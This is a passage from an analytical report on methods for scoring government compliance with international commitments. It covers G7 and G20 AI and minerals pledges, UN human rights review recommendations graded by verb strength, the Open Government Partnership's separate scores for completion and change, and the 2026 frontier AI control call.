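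The small-firm promise is easy to keep because members can "sustain" spending by holding it at its current level. ISED's *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, a page from Canada's industry department, lists the "existing and planned" investments that members shared after the summit. Canada's list begins with 174 million dollars over three years for adoption programmes. Such a list is good evidence that governments spend money on adoption, but readers would also need the budgets from before June 2025 to see whether the summit added any spending.

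The scores do not match small firms' use of AI well. According to ISED's *The SME AI adoption blueprint*, fewer than 10 percent of small companies in France and Italy use AI, yet both countries got +1. Japan got 0, although about 16 percent of its small and medium-sized companies report using AI. These figures come from different surveys and cover different sizes of company, so they don't prove that the scores are wrong. A better test would compare each country with its own earlier level, though much of any rise would still come from better and cheaper AI tools, which firms would have bought anyway.

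On energy, the G7 (2025) followed up in October with an Energy and AI Work Plan, in which members commit to work with industry and others on a further list of aims. The first is a secure and affordable power supply for AI data centres. This differs from the goal of using AI to improve energy systems, and could conflict with it if data centres push up electricity prices. A scorer who accepted the plan as compliance would be treating a new promise as the fulfilment of an old one.

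### The critical minerals roadmap

The lowest-scoring promise from Kananaskis was to develop a roadmap to promote "standards-based markets" for critical minerals, the raw materials needed for batteries, magnets and chips. In such markets, buyers would favour minerals that meet agreed standards for responsible production. Anyone could check whether the leaders had produced the roadmap, which Argus Media reported was due by the end of 2025.

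The G7's *Roadmap to Promote Standards-based Markets for Critical Minerals* (2025) appeared on time, dated 31 October. Yet the interim compliance score two months later was 25 percent, and the final score in June 2026 was 31 percent. In the final scoring, Canada, Italy, the UK, the United States and the EU got 0, while France, Germany and Japan got −1.

A missed deadline therefore cannot explain the result. Members also promised that the roadmap would set criteria for a minimum threshold in these markets, and that they would evaluate the effects on the market and work with groups ranging from mining countries to trade unions. The published roadmap left the criteria for later. In a June 2026 declaration, the G7 was still exploring measures such as price floors and joint purchasing.

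A score of 0 is therefore reasonable under the full wording. The −1 for three members is more puzzling, since all members shared the credit for a joint document. The analysts must have judged what each government did separately. If they had scored only whether the roadmap came out by the end of the year, every member would have received +1 and the result would have been 100 percent.

The roadmap's low score could mean that precise promises are easier to fail, or just that this one was harder to keep. A comparison with another promise from the same summit supports the first explanation. Leaders promised to "continue to support" responsible critical minerals projects, and members scored 81 percent on that. The same governments made both promises on the same subject in the same year, but the second didn't specify how much support would be enough. The roadmap's score is also unusually low for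 a trade promise, since the G7 Research Group's *G7 France* gives average compliance of 96 percent on trade from 2020 to 2024.

But the roadmap was also harder, because one government can support a mining project on its own, whereas common criteria require eight members to agree on rules that could raise costs for their own manufacturers. Vague wording also didn't guarantee a high score. The Kananaskis promises to "support countries facing debt challenges" and to foster a common understanding of transnational repression (the intimidation of exiles and dissidents abroad) each scored only 56 percent.

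The commitment's precise wording probably made the failure visible, and the difficulty of agreeing on criteria caused it. If the leaders had promised only to "support standards-based markets", analysts would have had a much weaker case for scoring the same actions −1.

### The G20's promise to work together on AI

In New Delhi in September 2023, G20 leaders promised to "work together to promote international cooperation" on AI and to further discussions on its international governance. Their stated aim was to unlock AI's potential, share its benefits equitably and reduce its risks. The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) gave all twenty members a compliance score of +1, or 100 percent.

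A member got +1 if it promoted cooperation and also furthered discussions on governance, 0 if it only promoted cooperation, and −1 if it did neither. The analysts reasoned that work on international governance is cooperative by nature, so one suitable discussion could meet both requirements. Verbal affirmation could count towards cooperation. A member did not need a new initiative, because "promote" also covered renewing old efforts.

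Argentina's entry shows how little a member needed to do to get credit. It includes a seminar on web accessibility and AI, where a panel discussed the need for regulation; a regional conference on AI and digital sovereignty; and a March 2024 UN General Assembly resolution calling for international cooperation on AI. The General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, so every G20 country could have claimed credit for it by not objecting. The group's own manual rules out credit for merely going along with a consensus when the promise is to "work towards" something.

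All twenty G20 members passed. The scoring period ran from September 2023 to October 2024 and included the Bletchley and Seoul summits, so a government could have failed only by deliberately avoiding AI diplomacy. The result is accurate in that the leaders promised cooperation and talks, and both took place. But the scores don't measure whether countries shared the benefits of AI more equitably or reduced its risks, and because every member passed, they don't show which members were active and which were passive.

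### Counting only full compliance

The published percentages give half credit for a score of 0. The table shows how the results change if only members with a score of +1 count. It includes all 20 Kananaskis promises that the group scored.

| Promise | +1 | 0 | −1 | Published score | Share in full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apulia: AI at work | 7 | 1 | 0 | 94% | 88% |
| Kananaskis: AI for small firms | 6 | 2 | 0 | 88% | 75% |
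| Kananaskis: AI in energy | 6 | 2 | 0 | 88% | 75% |
| Kananaskis: minerals roadmap | 0 | 5 | 3 | 31% | 0% |
| Kananaskis: all 20 promises | 106 | 45 | 9 | 80% | 66% |
| New Delhi: cooperation on AI | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The AI scores fall by up to 13 points, but their order stays the same, and the two AI promises from Kananaskis remain above the average for that summit. The change matters more for the roadmap, which scored 31 percent even though no member fully complied. For the AI promises, the choice of threshold has a larger effect than the choice between these two ways of counting. No conversion would lower the New Delhi score, because every member received full marks under the guideline.

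The group used to publish lower percentages because it presented the scores differently. Kokotsis and Kirton (2003) reported that members had kept their promises from the 2002 summit, also held in Kananaskis, 35 percent of the time. That figure was the raw average of 0.35 written as a percentage, and today's formula would convert it to about 68 percent. Under the old presentation, the 80 percent for Kananaskis in 2025 would be 61 percent.

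### Adjusting the scores for ambition

If governments get high marks for easy promises, an obvious remedy is to give those promises less weight. *Ambition-Adjusted G7 Commitments and Compliance* (Kirton 2026) proposed a way to do this, which the group also added to its manual. The paper measures ambition with the March 2026 verb lists, which mainly separate promises to do more than before from other promises. The low-ambition list includes "develop a roadmap".

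Kirton applied this to the interim scores from Kananaskis and reported that average compliance was 78 percent for the 12 high-ambition promises and 35 percent for the 8 low-ambition ones. This is surprising because ambitious promises should be harder to keep.

Most of that gap comes from the method. In its description of the steps, the Global Governance Program explains that the scores of the low-ambition promises are cut in half before the two groups are combined:

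0.60 × 78 + 0.40 × 35 = 60.8, or 61 percent after adjustment

The halving is a reasonable penalty for easy promises, but 35 percent is then a penalised score and no longer a rate of compliance. The original figure follows from the overall interim average of 75 percent:

(20 × 75 − 12 × 78) ÷ 8 = 564 ÷ 8 = 70.5 percent

The inputs are rounded to whole numbers, so the true figure could lie between 68.5 and 72.5 percent. Doubling the 35 gives 70, which is within that range. The gap between high and low ambition is therefore about 7 points instead of 43.

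Kirton prints the ratings for every commitment from 1975 and 1996 but not for those from 2025, so the separate scores in the interim report allow a more direct check. Applying the verb lists to the 20 promises produces the same split of 12 and 8, and the same 78 percent average for the ambitious group. The other group averages 71 percent, but 78 percent without the minerals roadmap, so the whole interim gap depends on that one promise. In the final scores of June 2026, the ambitious group averages 84 percent and the other group 74 percent, or 80 percent without the roadmap.

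Kirton also compares the 2025 result with the 1996 summit in Lyon, where ambitious promises averaged 78 percent compliance and low-ambition ones 60 percent. The 1996 scores were not halved, so the two gaps are not comparable. The 1996 gap is real, but it also rests on very few promises. Two of the nine low-ambition promises, one on sanctions against Iraq and Libya and one on a Korean energy project, scored 25 percent each. Without them, the low-ambition average would be 70 percent.

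An earlier study from the same group came to the opposite conclusion. Burton's *Do Ambitious G7 Commitments Secure Less Compliance?* (2016) examined 108 commitments from six summits and found that compliance fell as ambition rose, with a correlation of −0.78. Burton measured ambition by whether a commitment names an instrument, which a government controls directly, or an outcome, such as faster growth, which it does not. Commitments that name both rank highest. Burton compared average ambition with average compliance for each summit, so the correlation may rest on only six data points.

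Neither measure works well for the AI promises. Under Kirton's verb-based measure, the small-firm promise has low ambition, and its score would drop from 88 percent to 44 percent. The energy promise would keep its 88 percent, although neither promise sets a minimum amount of work. The New Delhi promise to talk about AI would count as ambitious under both measures, because it contains the verb "promote" and names both an instrument (cooperation) and an outcome (the equitable sharing of AI's benefits). The minerals roadmap has low ambition under Kirton's measure, even though it has a named product and a deadline.

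## Grading the word "consider": recommendations in UN human rights reviews

The G7 Research Group has no rule for how much consideration fulfils a promise to "consider" something. Researchers who study the UN's Universal Periodic Review (UPR) have a finer verb scale and thousands of recommendations to apply it to. In the UPR, states examine one another's human rights records, and each country is reviewed about every four and a half years. Other governments recommend actions, and the state under review either accepts each recommendation or "notes" it, which in practice means declining it. The recommendations have no legal force.

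*Beyond promises* (2014) is a study by UPR Info, a Geneva non-profit that follows the review process. It covers the first cycle, which ended in 2012. All 193 UN members took part, and they accepted 74 percent of the more than 21,000 recommendations they received. The UN has no official procedure for checking what governments do between reviews. It encourages them to report at mid-term but doesn't require it.

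### McMahon's five levels

Edward McMahon, a professor at the University of Vermont, worked with UPR Info to grade each recommendation by its operative verb. The table lists the verbs for each level, from UPR Info's *Action category* (2016), and each level's share of the 11,527 recommendations in the 2014 study.

| Level | What the recommendation asks for | Example verbs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
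| 1 | Minimal action, such as requesting help or sharing information | call on, seek, share | 1% |
| 2 | Continuing existing action | continue, maintain, pursue, sustain | 14% |
| 3 | Considering a change | consider, explore, examine, assess, study, review, revise | 8% |
| 4 | General action | promote, strengthen, encourage, ensure, address, take steps towards | 43% |
| 5 | Specific action | adopt, ratify, abolish, establish, investigate, develop | 34% |

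If a recommendation opens with two verbs, the second takes priority, so "continue and strengthen" is level 4. If it contains two different actions of equal weight, the coder generally uses the first. A general request that names a specific means, such as improving women's rights by amending the family code, is level 5. McMahon coded the recommendations without looking at which state had made or received them. This guards against favouring particular countries, but doesn't show whether a second coder would have chosen the same levels.

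A few verbs are oddly placed. "Revise" is at level 3 with "consider", although a government that revises a law has changed it. "Develop" is at level 5 even when the recommending state is vague about what it wants developed.

States often use "consider" to soften a recommendation on a controversial issue. UPR Info points out that soft phrasing can make it easy for a government to accept a recommendation and later claim to have complied. McMahon (2013), in *The Universal Periodic Review*, compared states' recommendations with the proposals civil society groups had made beforehand. Most of the states' versions were more general, which left the government under review more room to define compliance for itself.

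### How UPR Info measured follow-through

Two and a half years after each review, UPR Info asked governments, non-governmental organisations (NGOs), national human rights institutions and UN agencies what had happened to 20,452 recommendations in 165 countries. It received more than 800 submissions from civil society, 37 from UN agencies, 27 from human rights institutions and only 30 mid-term reports from governments. The mix of respondents varied by country, from all four groups for Kenya to only NGOs for the United States.

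These accounts often conflicted, so UPR Info averaged them. A claim of full implementation counted as 1, partial implementation as 0.5 and no action as 0. An average of 0.66 or more meant "fully implemented", 0.33 to 0.65 meant "partially implemented", and anything lower meant "not implemented".

The cut-offs favour reports of progress. If a government claims full implementation and an NGO reports partial implementation, the average is 0.75 and the recommendation counts as fully implemented. If the government claims full implementation and two NGOs report no implementation, the average is 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33, which is just enough for partial implementation. A third NGO reporting the same would lower the average to 0.25, and the recommendation would count as not implemented. The result can therefore depend on how many organisations reply.

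UPR Info found that 48 percent of recommendations had "triggered action", meaning that states had implemented them fully (18 percent) or partially (30 percent). States had not implemented another 48 percent, and the comments on the remaining 4 percent gave too little information to tell. UPR Info's *On the road to implementation* (2012) had earlier reported that states had fully or partially implemented about 40 percent.

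The 48 percent covers only the 11,527 recommendations on which someone commented. Counting the other 8,925 as failures would lower the rate to 27 percent and the rate of full implementation to 10 percent. UPR Info attributes the missing comments to a lack of expertise, knowledge or staff among the organisations it asked, so some of those recommendations must have led to action, and these figures are lower bounds. UPR Info also argues that the true rate may be higher than 48 percent, since NGOs tend to be critical and governments still had half of the period left. But the summary of its study gives 48 percent as the rate for UPR recommendations in general, not just for those that received comments.

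"Triggered" is also too strong, because UPR Info did not test whether the review caused the action. Governments had acted on 55 percent of the recommendations they accepted, but also on 19 percent of those they declined. Some governments may have changed their minds about declined recommendations under pressure from the review. Others would probably have acted anyway, and the same must be true for some accepted recommendations.

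### Softer verbs and higher rates

Follow-through varied considerably by verb level. The table omits recommendations that UPR Info could not assess, which made up 24 percent of level 1 and at most about 5 percent of any other level.

| Level | Fully implemented | Partially implemented | Not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: minimal action | 33% | 20% | 23% |
| 2: continuing | 30% | 34% | 31% |
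| 3: considering | 26% | 21% | 48% |
| 4: general action | 16% | 36% | 45% |
| 5: specific action | 13% | 22% | 62% |

The rate of full implementation falls at every step from level 1 to level 5. UPR Info attributes this to states complying more readily when a recommendation demands less of them. It adds that a government can present even minimal action as progress on a level 4 recommendation, so the results depend on how action is scored as much as on what states do. The verb alone can't account for the whole difference, because the levels also differ in subject and in how welcome the recommendations were. Level 5 includes requests to abolish the death penalty, a subject on which states left 77 percent of recommendations unimplemented, and the rates combine accepted and declined recommendations.

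Kirton and Rapson found the reverse for the G20, probably because G20 leaders choose the verbs for their own promises, whereas in the UPR another government chooses the verb and may use a strong one because the state under review is reluctant. Voluntary pledges that governments made during their own reviews fit this explanation. They had the highest rate of action, at 66 percent, although they made up only about 1 percent of the recommendations in the study.

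Nearly half of the level 3 recommendations were not implemented, which is puzzling because considering something takes little effort. UPR Info's explanation is that "consider" tends to appear where the issue is controversial and the state under review does not support the change. That explains why a government would not make the change, but not why it would not even consider it. Many of the people who commented probably looked for the change itself, or saw no sign of discussions inside a ministry. UPR Info's index has no separate threshold for "consider", so each commenter had to decide what the word required.

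Later work has also applied the scale to what states ask for. In *Evolution Not Revolution*, McMahon and Johnson (2016) compared the action levels with how democratic the recommending states were. *The Universal Periodic Review* (2026), a book about the United Kingdom's reviews, charts the action levels of the recommendations the country received in its first three reviews.

### Three thresholds for "consider"

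One level 3 recommendation in the Universal Periodic Review (UPR) asks a government to consider alternatives to detention for migrants without legal status. A scorer could set the threshold for compliance at an official statement, a documented review or a published decision with reasons.

An official statement would be enough to show that a country was considering a recommendation. For instance, its ambassador could tell the UN Human Rights Council that the government was looking into alternatives. Such a statement is easy to check, and any government can make one without revealing confidential discussions. The objection is that a statement doesn't prove the government is considering anything. After declining some of the recommendations it received, Malaysia wrote that it "does not completely reject the possibility of revisiting" them. At this threshold, that sentence would count as evidence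 that Malaysia was considering all the recommendations it had just declined.

A documented review requires evidence that an identifiable body examined the proposal. The interior ministry might publish a study of what reporting requirements would cost and how many migrants would abscond, or a parliamentary committee might take evidence on the question. Haiti's response to calls for a national human rights institution fell short of this standard because it was only a statement, but it named options that outsiders could follow up. Haiti declined the recommendations but said it was considering whether to expand its ombudsman's office or create a new body. Within two years the ombudsman's office had received "A status" from the international committee that accredits such institutions.

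Critics can object that a government may commission a review after making up its mind, in which case the scorer is only counting activity. Governments that publish their internal work also have an advantage, as in the G7 scoring.

A published decision with reasons is the most demanding of the three, and it gives outsiders an argument to examine. The UPR already has something close to it, since governments are supposed to explain why they decline a recommendation. But a promise to consider doesn't include a promise to decide, so a government still studying a hard question in good faith would fail. A government could also pass without considering anything. In February 2009 Denmark recommended that Canada reconsider its position on the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Canada declined, citing concerns about the wording. It would have passed because it gave a public decision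 and a reason, even though it refused to reconsider. Canada endorsed the declaration 21 months later.

Requiring a documented review comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "consider", which is to examine a proposal before deciding on it. This standard works best if the scorer also requires that the review address the particular proposal and that at least part of it take place after the promise. A reasoned decision is then further evidence of compliance but is not required.

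### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026. In the official text from the President of the Republic of Finland, the signatories ask companies to develop safety protocols with mandatory testing before release. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". The institution would be able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

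The verb for the new institution is "explore". *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) paraphrases it as "consider", but both verbs are at level 3 on McMahon's scale. In the Finnish press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), Stubb encourages UN members to take action so that such institutions exist, and "take action" is at level 4. A scorer who used the press release would therefore be testing a stronger request than the one the leaders signed.

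The request to companies is at level 5 because its verb is "develop". The sentence to UN members is harder to grade because it also begins with two verbs, "build on" and "explore". If the second takes priority, the sentence is at level 3. But the verbs have different objects, so a coder could treat them as separate actions and go by the first, which is not on McMahon's lists. Splitting the sentence and scoring the new institution separately avoids the problem.

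It is also unclear whom to score. The request is addressed to all 193 UN members, but leaders from only 20 of them endorsed it at launch, and the other 173 had promised nothing. In the UPR, each government has to accept or note a recommendation, so a scorer knows its position. The Call requires no such response, though more leaders can still endorse it. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed at launch, and Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* cautions that a missing signature does not amount to opposition. The fairest approach is to score the 20 signatory states on what they asked of UN members, themselves included, and to report on the others separately.

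An official statement would be a very low threshold here. Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of 194 statements at the General Assembly's debate that month, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). If any mention of AI were enough, about two-thirds would pass. The scorer would at least have to require a statement about the proposed institution.

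A refusal is harder to score. On 23 September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He was rejecting global governance in general, and the remark does not show that the United States had examined this institution or its three functions. A lenient scorer might still accept it as a decision with reasons, because it is a public position that clearly bears on the proposal.

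Norway's conduct since the launch shows how other activity could be mistaken for exploring the proposal. On 12 November its digitalisation minister signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two governments committed to explore closer dialogue on international AI governance and to look for ways to reinforce cooperation in multilateral forums, but they did not mention a new institution. A scorer who counted any cooperation on AI governance would give Norway credit, but the statement is not evidence that Norway explored the proposal it had launched seven weeks earlier.

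The special UN summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November is slightly better evidence. Lulu Ranne, a Finnish minister, said that the summit had heeded the Call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, but this is a sponsor's assessment of its own initiative. Barbados's prime minister gave the claim some support by saying that participants had urged backing for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). But the summit's call to action urged more investment in AI capacity in the Global South. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to begin discussions on a framework for managing AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), which suggests he thought they had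 not yet begun.

Better evidence that a government had explored the proposal would include:

- an options paper that compares a new institution with the existing UN scientific panel and dialogue on AI
- a parliamentary inquiry or public consultation on whether to create it
- a formal submission to the UN on which of the three functions the government would accept, and on what terms
- a General Assembly resolution that commissions a study of the options, together with the positions governments took in negotiating it

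The options paper or the inquiry would meet the documented-review threshold for one country, as would the submission if it contained some analysis. The resolution would show that UN members had started to explore the idea together, but a government should get no credit merely for letting it pass by consensus. To meet the highest threshold, a government would have to publish its decision to support, oppose or postpone the institution and explain why.

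The Call has no deadline, but Guterres asked governments at Bridgetown to develop the framework within a year, so November 2027 is a reasonable date for a first assessment. By then, a government that has seriously explored the idea should be able to show some results, even if it has not made a decision.

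## Scoring completion and change separately: the Open Government Partnership

The G7 and UN schemes give each promise a single score, so a government that finishes a planned study can get the same mark as one that changes how it treats people. The Open Government Partnership (OGP), founded in 2011, scores completion and change separately. Its members write voluntary action plans with civil society groups to make government more transparent, participatory and accountable. By July 2026 the plans of 73 countries and 143 local governments contained 5,737 commitments, according to the *OGP Data Dashboard*.

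An Independent Reporting Mechanism (IRM) assesses each commitment in the national plans. The IRM is part of OGP's secretariat, but it reports to a panel of outside experts and has the final say over what it publishes.

### From verifiability to early results

Under the Open Government Partnership's *Independent Reporting Mechanism Procedures Manual* (2025), researchers assess a commitment when the government submits its plan and again when the plan ends. They first decide whether the commitment is verifiable, meaning that its aims are clear and it contains activities that someone can objectively check. A commitment that fails this test gets no further assessment. If it passes, researchers ask whether it would make some part of government more open, and how much it could change. When the plan ends, they score how far the government completed the commitment and what changed as a result.

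| Code | Earlier levels | Levels in the 2025 manual |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Reported as verifiable or not | Yes, no |
| Relevance to open government | Scored for each of three values | Yes, no |
| Potential to change things | None, minor, moderate, transformative | Unclear, modest, substantial |
| Completion | Not started, limited, substantial, complete | The same four, plus "no evidence available" |
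| Change in practice | Worsened, did not change, marginal, major, outstanding | No notable results, moderate, significant |

The IRM revised its approach in 2020 and introduced the new scale for potential in 2021. The new thresholds are clearer. "Substantial" requires binding changes across government, while a website, a training course or a pilot project is usually "modest". "Unclear" covers commitments that continue existing practice with no sign of added value. The score therefore includes a baseline of existing practice, which the G7 method mostly lacks.

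The levels for change are harder to tell apart. Both "moderate" and "significant" require "meaningful changes" in practices, policies or institutions, or in the conditions for public trust. A significant result must also be likely to last, so the researcher has to predict whether it will. The new scale also drops the old "worsened" level, so it has no score for a commitment that made government less open.

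The rule for missing evidence is more careful than the G7 Research Group's. A researcher searches the government's OGP website, then tries at least twice to reach the responsible official, using two different means. If that fails, the researcher records the efforts and the lack of evidence in the report.

These codes are now in transition. In February 2026 OGP's steering committee replaced the action plan with the individual commitment as the scheme's basic unit. The Open Government Partnership's *Independent Reporting Mechanism Accountability Report 2025/26* (2026) explains that the IRM has paused its initial reviews of plans received after 4 February. The IRM still scores completion and change when existing plans end. The Open Government Partnership's *Updated OGP Action Framework (2026)* (2026) describes the replacement method as still in development.

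### Most commitments completed, few with major change

The dashboard gives a share for potential, completion and change. The table compares July 2026 with the dashboard's figures from June 2024.

| Measure | June 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Could change the status quo | 40% of 4,615 | 43% of 4,646 |
| Substantially or fully completed | 60% of 3,055 | 57% of 4,252 |
| Made government significantly more open | 23% of 2,537 | 15% of 3,377 |

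In 2026 the completion rate was almost four times the rate of significant change. The two rates cover different sets of commitments, because the IRM has not scored every commitment on every measure, but this probably does not explain such a large gap.

The fall from 23 to 15 percent is not good evidence that governments are doing worse. The percentages work out to about 580 commitments with significant change in 2024 and about 510 in 2026, even though the IRM had assessed 840 more commitments by then. New assessments cannot reduce the number of past successes, so OGP must have removed or reclassified some of those successes. The switch from the old levels to the new ones may explain this, but OGP gives no reason on the dashboard.

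Older figures show a similar gap. *OGP Vital Signs* (Falla Lopez 2021), a ten-year review by OGP's secretariat, reported that governments had substantially or fully completed about two-thirds of their commitments and that about one in five had produced strong early results. Only about 1 percent reached "outstanding" in the latest round. Falla Lopez averaged the rates for each plan and weighted countries equally, so these numbers are not directly comparable with the dashboard's.

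Summit pledges may be completed about as often as OGP commitments. Falla Lopez cites an OGP study that found a similar completion rate for pledges from the 2016 Anti-Corruption Summit in London.

### A British commitment on algorithms

In its 2021–2023 action plan, the United Kingdom promised to help ensure that citizens had "clear and effective mechanisms" to challenge decisions made with the help of algorithms. The milestones were much weaker. Officials would "gauge the feasibility of conducting a scoping exercise" on existing legal requirements for appeals, and research what the public knew about existing mechanisms.

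The Open Government Partnership's *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability (UK0100)* reports that the IRM rated the commitment verifiable, relevant and "complete", but with "unclear" potential and "no notable results". Officials did the scoping work while preparing a data protection bill and decided it was too early to include appeal mechanisms. They also consulted about 100 private-sector representatives.

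The commitment would have received full marks if only completion were scored, but its low score for change is reasonable. The government was already piloting algorithmic transparency reports when it made the commitment, and a report on how an algorithm works doesn't give anyone a way to appeal. A more generous researcher might have called the result moderate, because the government published its first reports in June 2022.

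The same pattern holds for the plan as a whole. The Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom Results Report 2021-2023* (2024) rates all nine commitments as complete or substantially complete, but finds early results for five and significant results for one. It attributes the limited results partly to vague milestones, which often left commitments unable to achieve their aims.

The significant result came from a commitment on public procurement, on which the government spends about £300 billion a year. Its scores are harder to accept. The government met its target for publishing tenders, but missed its target for publishing contract awards within 90 days and did not publish the progress reports it had promised. The IRM still counted the commitment as at least substantially complete. It rated the change significant because Parliament had passed the Procurement Act 2023, which would require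 authorities to publish much more about their contracts.

The Act was due to take effect in February 2025, two months after the IRM published its report, so the IRM based its score for change on a new law, which is an output, and on a forecast of how authorities would behave under it. The IRM also reported Transparency International UK's warning that the Act had too few safeguards against the abuse of emergency contracts. Because the scale has no negative levels, the IRM could not weigh that risk against the gains in its score.

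### The costs of scoring change

A researcher can often establish completion from a document or a date, but assessing change requires a judgment about what matters. In the British case, the draft results report released for public comment listed six commitments with early results, while the final version listed five. Both versions listed all nine commitments as complete.

Scoring change also takes time. Researchers interview officials and civil society groups, and then IRM staff and an outside expert review the draft. The government and its civil society partners have 21 days to comment, and the public has another 14. Under the system before 2020, research, drafting and review took 8 to 12 months per report, according to the Open Government Partnership. In the year to March 2026, the IRM released 48 publications, including 24 results reports, with the help of 80 outside researchers, reviewers,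 editors and translators. It spent about $256,000, excluding salaries. Few of the academics and non-profits who score AI declarations could match those resources.

Even so, the IRM often assesses results too early, because it counts only changes within the period of the plan, which was usually two years. Nigeria promised a register of companies' real owners in its 2017–2019 plan but did not create the legal framework until 2020, after the plan had ended. Falla Lopez calls the early results figure a "significant undercount" and warns that it is misleading as a measure of OGP's total effect. Some of the people consulted for the Open Government Partnership's *What We Heard Report* (2026) also asked the IRM not to penalise governments for slow reforms, and to justify its ratings more clearly. A later assessment would capture more results, but more of them would have causes other than the plan.

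Even within two years, it is hard to tell what a commitment caused. The IRM credited the British commitment on open justice with moderate results, including better access to remote court hearings. But Parliament had separately passed legislation to expand that access, and the pandemic had already moved many hearings online. The IRM also found that British commitments tied to existing programmes had stronger results because they had staff and money. This finding is useful for designing commitments, but such programmes are also the most likely to have produced the same results without OGP. Under its manual, the IRM assesses what implementation "led to", but the manual has no test for what would have happened otherwise.

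### How reliable the scores are

The IRM's raters have not been consistent over time. Falla Lopez cites earlier research that attributed a drop in "transformative" ratings between 2012 and 2014 to measurement error by the IRM. In 2015 the IRM began to require a "transformative" rating for "starred commitments", its public award for the best commitments. Raters then seem to have become stricter about giving that rating.

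Several people check each report, which should catch plain mistakes. But the reviewers work from the first researcher's draft, so their approval is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who scored the commitment separately. The expert panel's three quality checks in 2025–26 focused on recommendations, procedural requirements and report summaries, not on the scores for change. The UNCAC Coalition's *Paper on good practices of anti corruption monitoring mechanisms* (2026), an outside comparison, covers the IRM's transparency, inclusiveness and follow-up, which don't show whether a second researcher would reach the same score.

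Another way to test the scores is to compare them with measures from outside OGP. Falla Lopez found that countries with strong OGP results on fiscal transparency had also improved more on an independent measure of it, but found no such relationship for open contracting. The comparison gives the scores mixed support and cannot separate OGP's influence from a government's existing commitment to reform.

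### Whether scoring encourages easy promises

Governments were writing easy commitments before the IRM scored ambition. More than half of those in the first round would have had minimal effect even if fully carried out, and some governments had finished the promised work before the plan began. OGP's steering committee therefore asked the IRM to measure each commitment's potential effect.

A government that wanted a high completion rate would still have reason to choose less ambitious commitments. *Ambitions and Realities in OGP Commitments* found that governments were less likely to complete commitments with high potential impact, and less likely to complete new commitments than ones that reflected existing policy. They were more likely to complete specific commitments, whereas Kirton and Rapson found lower G20 compliance when a promise contained a date. Falla Lopez found no clear relationship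 between ambition and completion, but compared whole plans, which can hide differences between individual commitments.

Evidence that governments respond to this incentive is weak. The share of commitments with moderate or transformative potential fell from 55 percent in the mid-2010s to 41 percent in the last round Falla Lopez examined. The fall was not statistically significant, stricter raters may explain part of it, and completion did not rise to match. There is also no comparison group of similar governments that wrote plans without being scored. One participant in OGP's recent consultation said much of what governments put in their plans is already under way, but that could be just as true of unscored plans.

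Keeping OGP membership requires much less than earning high scores. Under the new framework, a country remains active if it has at least one commitment under way, according to the Open Government Partnership's *FAQs on the updated Action Framework 2026* (2026). It loses its membership automatically after four years without one. It can also lose membership for repeatedly failing to consult civil society or to make any progress, but not because its completed commitments changed nothing. This protects governments that try difficult reforms, but a government can also meet the activity rule with one easy commitment.

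### Two platforms from the New Delhi Declaration

The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 is well suited to separate scores for completion and change, because its initiatives include platforms that governments could launch without anyone using them. BABL AI's *New Delhi Declaration Unites 89 Countries Behind Global Vision* describes the Global AI Impact Commons as a way to spread successful AI applications across countries. The Trusted AI Commons is for sharing tools, benchmarks and good practices for secure development.

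The declaration would probably fail the IRM's first test because governments only "take note of" its initiatives, which leaves a researcher no activity to check. A scorer could instead assess the platforms against their stated purposes, but the result would describe the work of whoever runs them, not the compliance of every endorser. Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, counted 88 endorsers, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* lists 91 countries and international organisations. Neither figure measures how many will contribute to a platform or use one.

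Reasonable thresholds for the two platforms would be:

| Platform | Launched | Used |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Impact Commons | A named operator runs a public catalogue, with enough detail for others to copy the applications | An organisation in another country adopts an application it found there |
| Trusted AI Commons | Outsiders can obtain working tools and benchmarks, with a named maintainer for each | A developer or regulator runs one and changes a system or a decision because of the result |

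An empty website would count as limited completion. Visits and downloads would show interest, but a ministry can download a benchmark and never run it. If a health ministry found a screening tool in the Impact Commons and introduced it in its clinics, that would be a moderate result, or a significant one if the ministry also had the budget and staff to keep using it. The scorer would have to leave out applications that had spread between countries before the catalogue listed them.

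The evidence from February 2026 shows only that both platforms were announced. BABL AI lists them among the initiatives announced alongside the declaration, but that listing is not enough to score them as "launched". NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026) reports that Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister, called the summit a "grand success" and cited more than $250 billion in promised infrastructure investment, but those promises are not evidence that either platform works.

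Reports from the week of the summit also do not justify scoring the platforms as failures in December 2026, because an operator could have opened either one in the ten months since. Under the IRM's rule, a researcher would have to search the platforms' own pages and contact the responsible officials at least twice before recording "no evidence available". Without that work, the fair entry for each platform is "announced", with launch and use left unscored.

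## AI safety institutes and the risk of scoring activity as compliance

Governments followed up the Bletchley and Seoul summits mainly by setting up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. These institutes have a longer record than the two New Delhi platforms. Nine countries and the EU formed an international network of institutes in November 2024, and its members have since run joint tests, met several times and published guidance. The signatories score almost perfectly if a scorer counts activity, but much lower if the scorer asks what they promised to deliver or what they would have done anyway.

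### What states promised at the two summits

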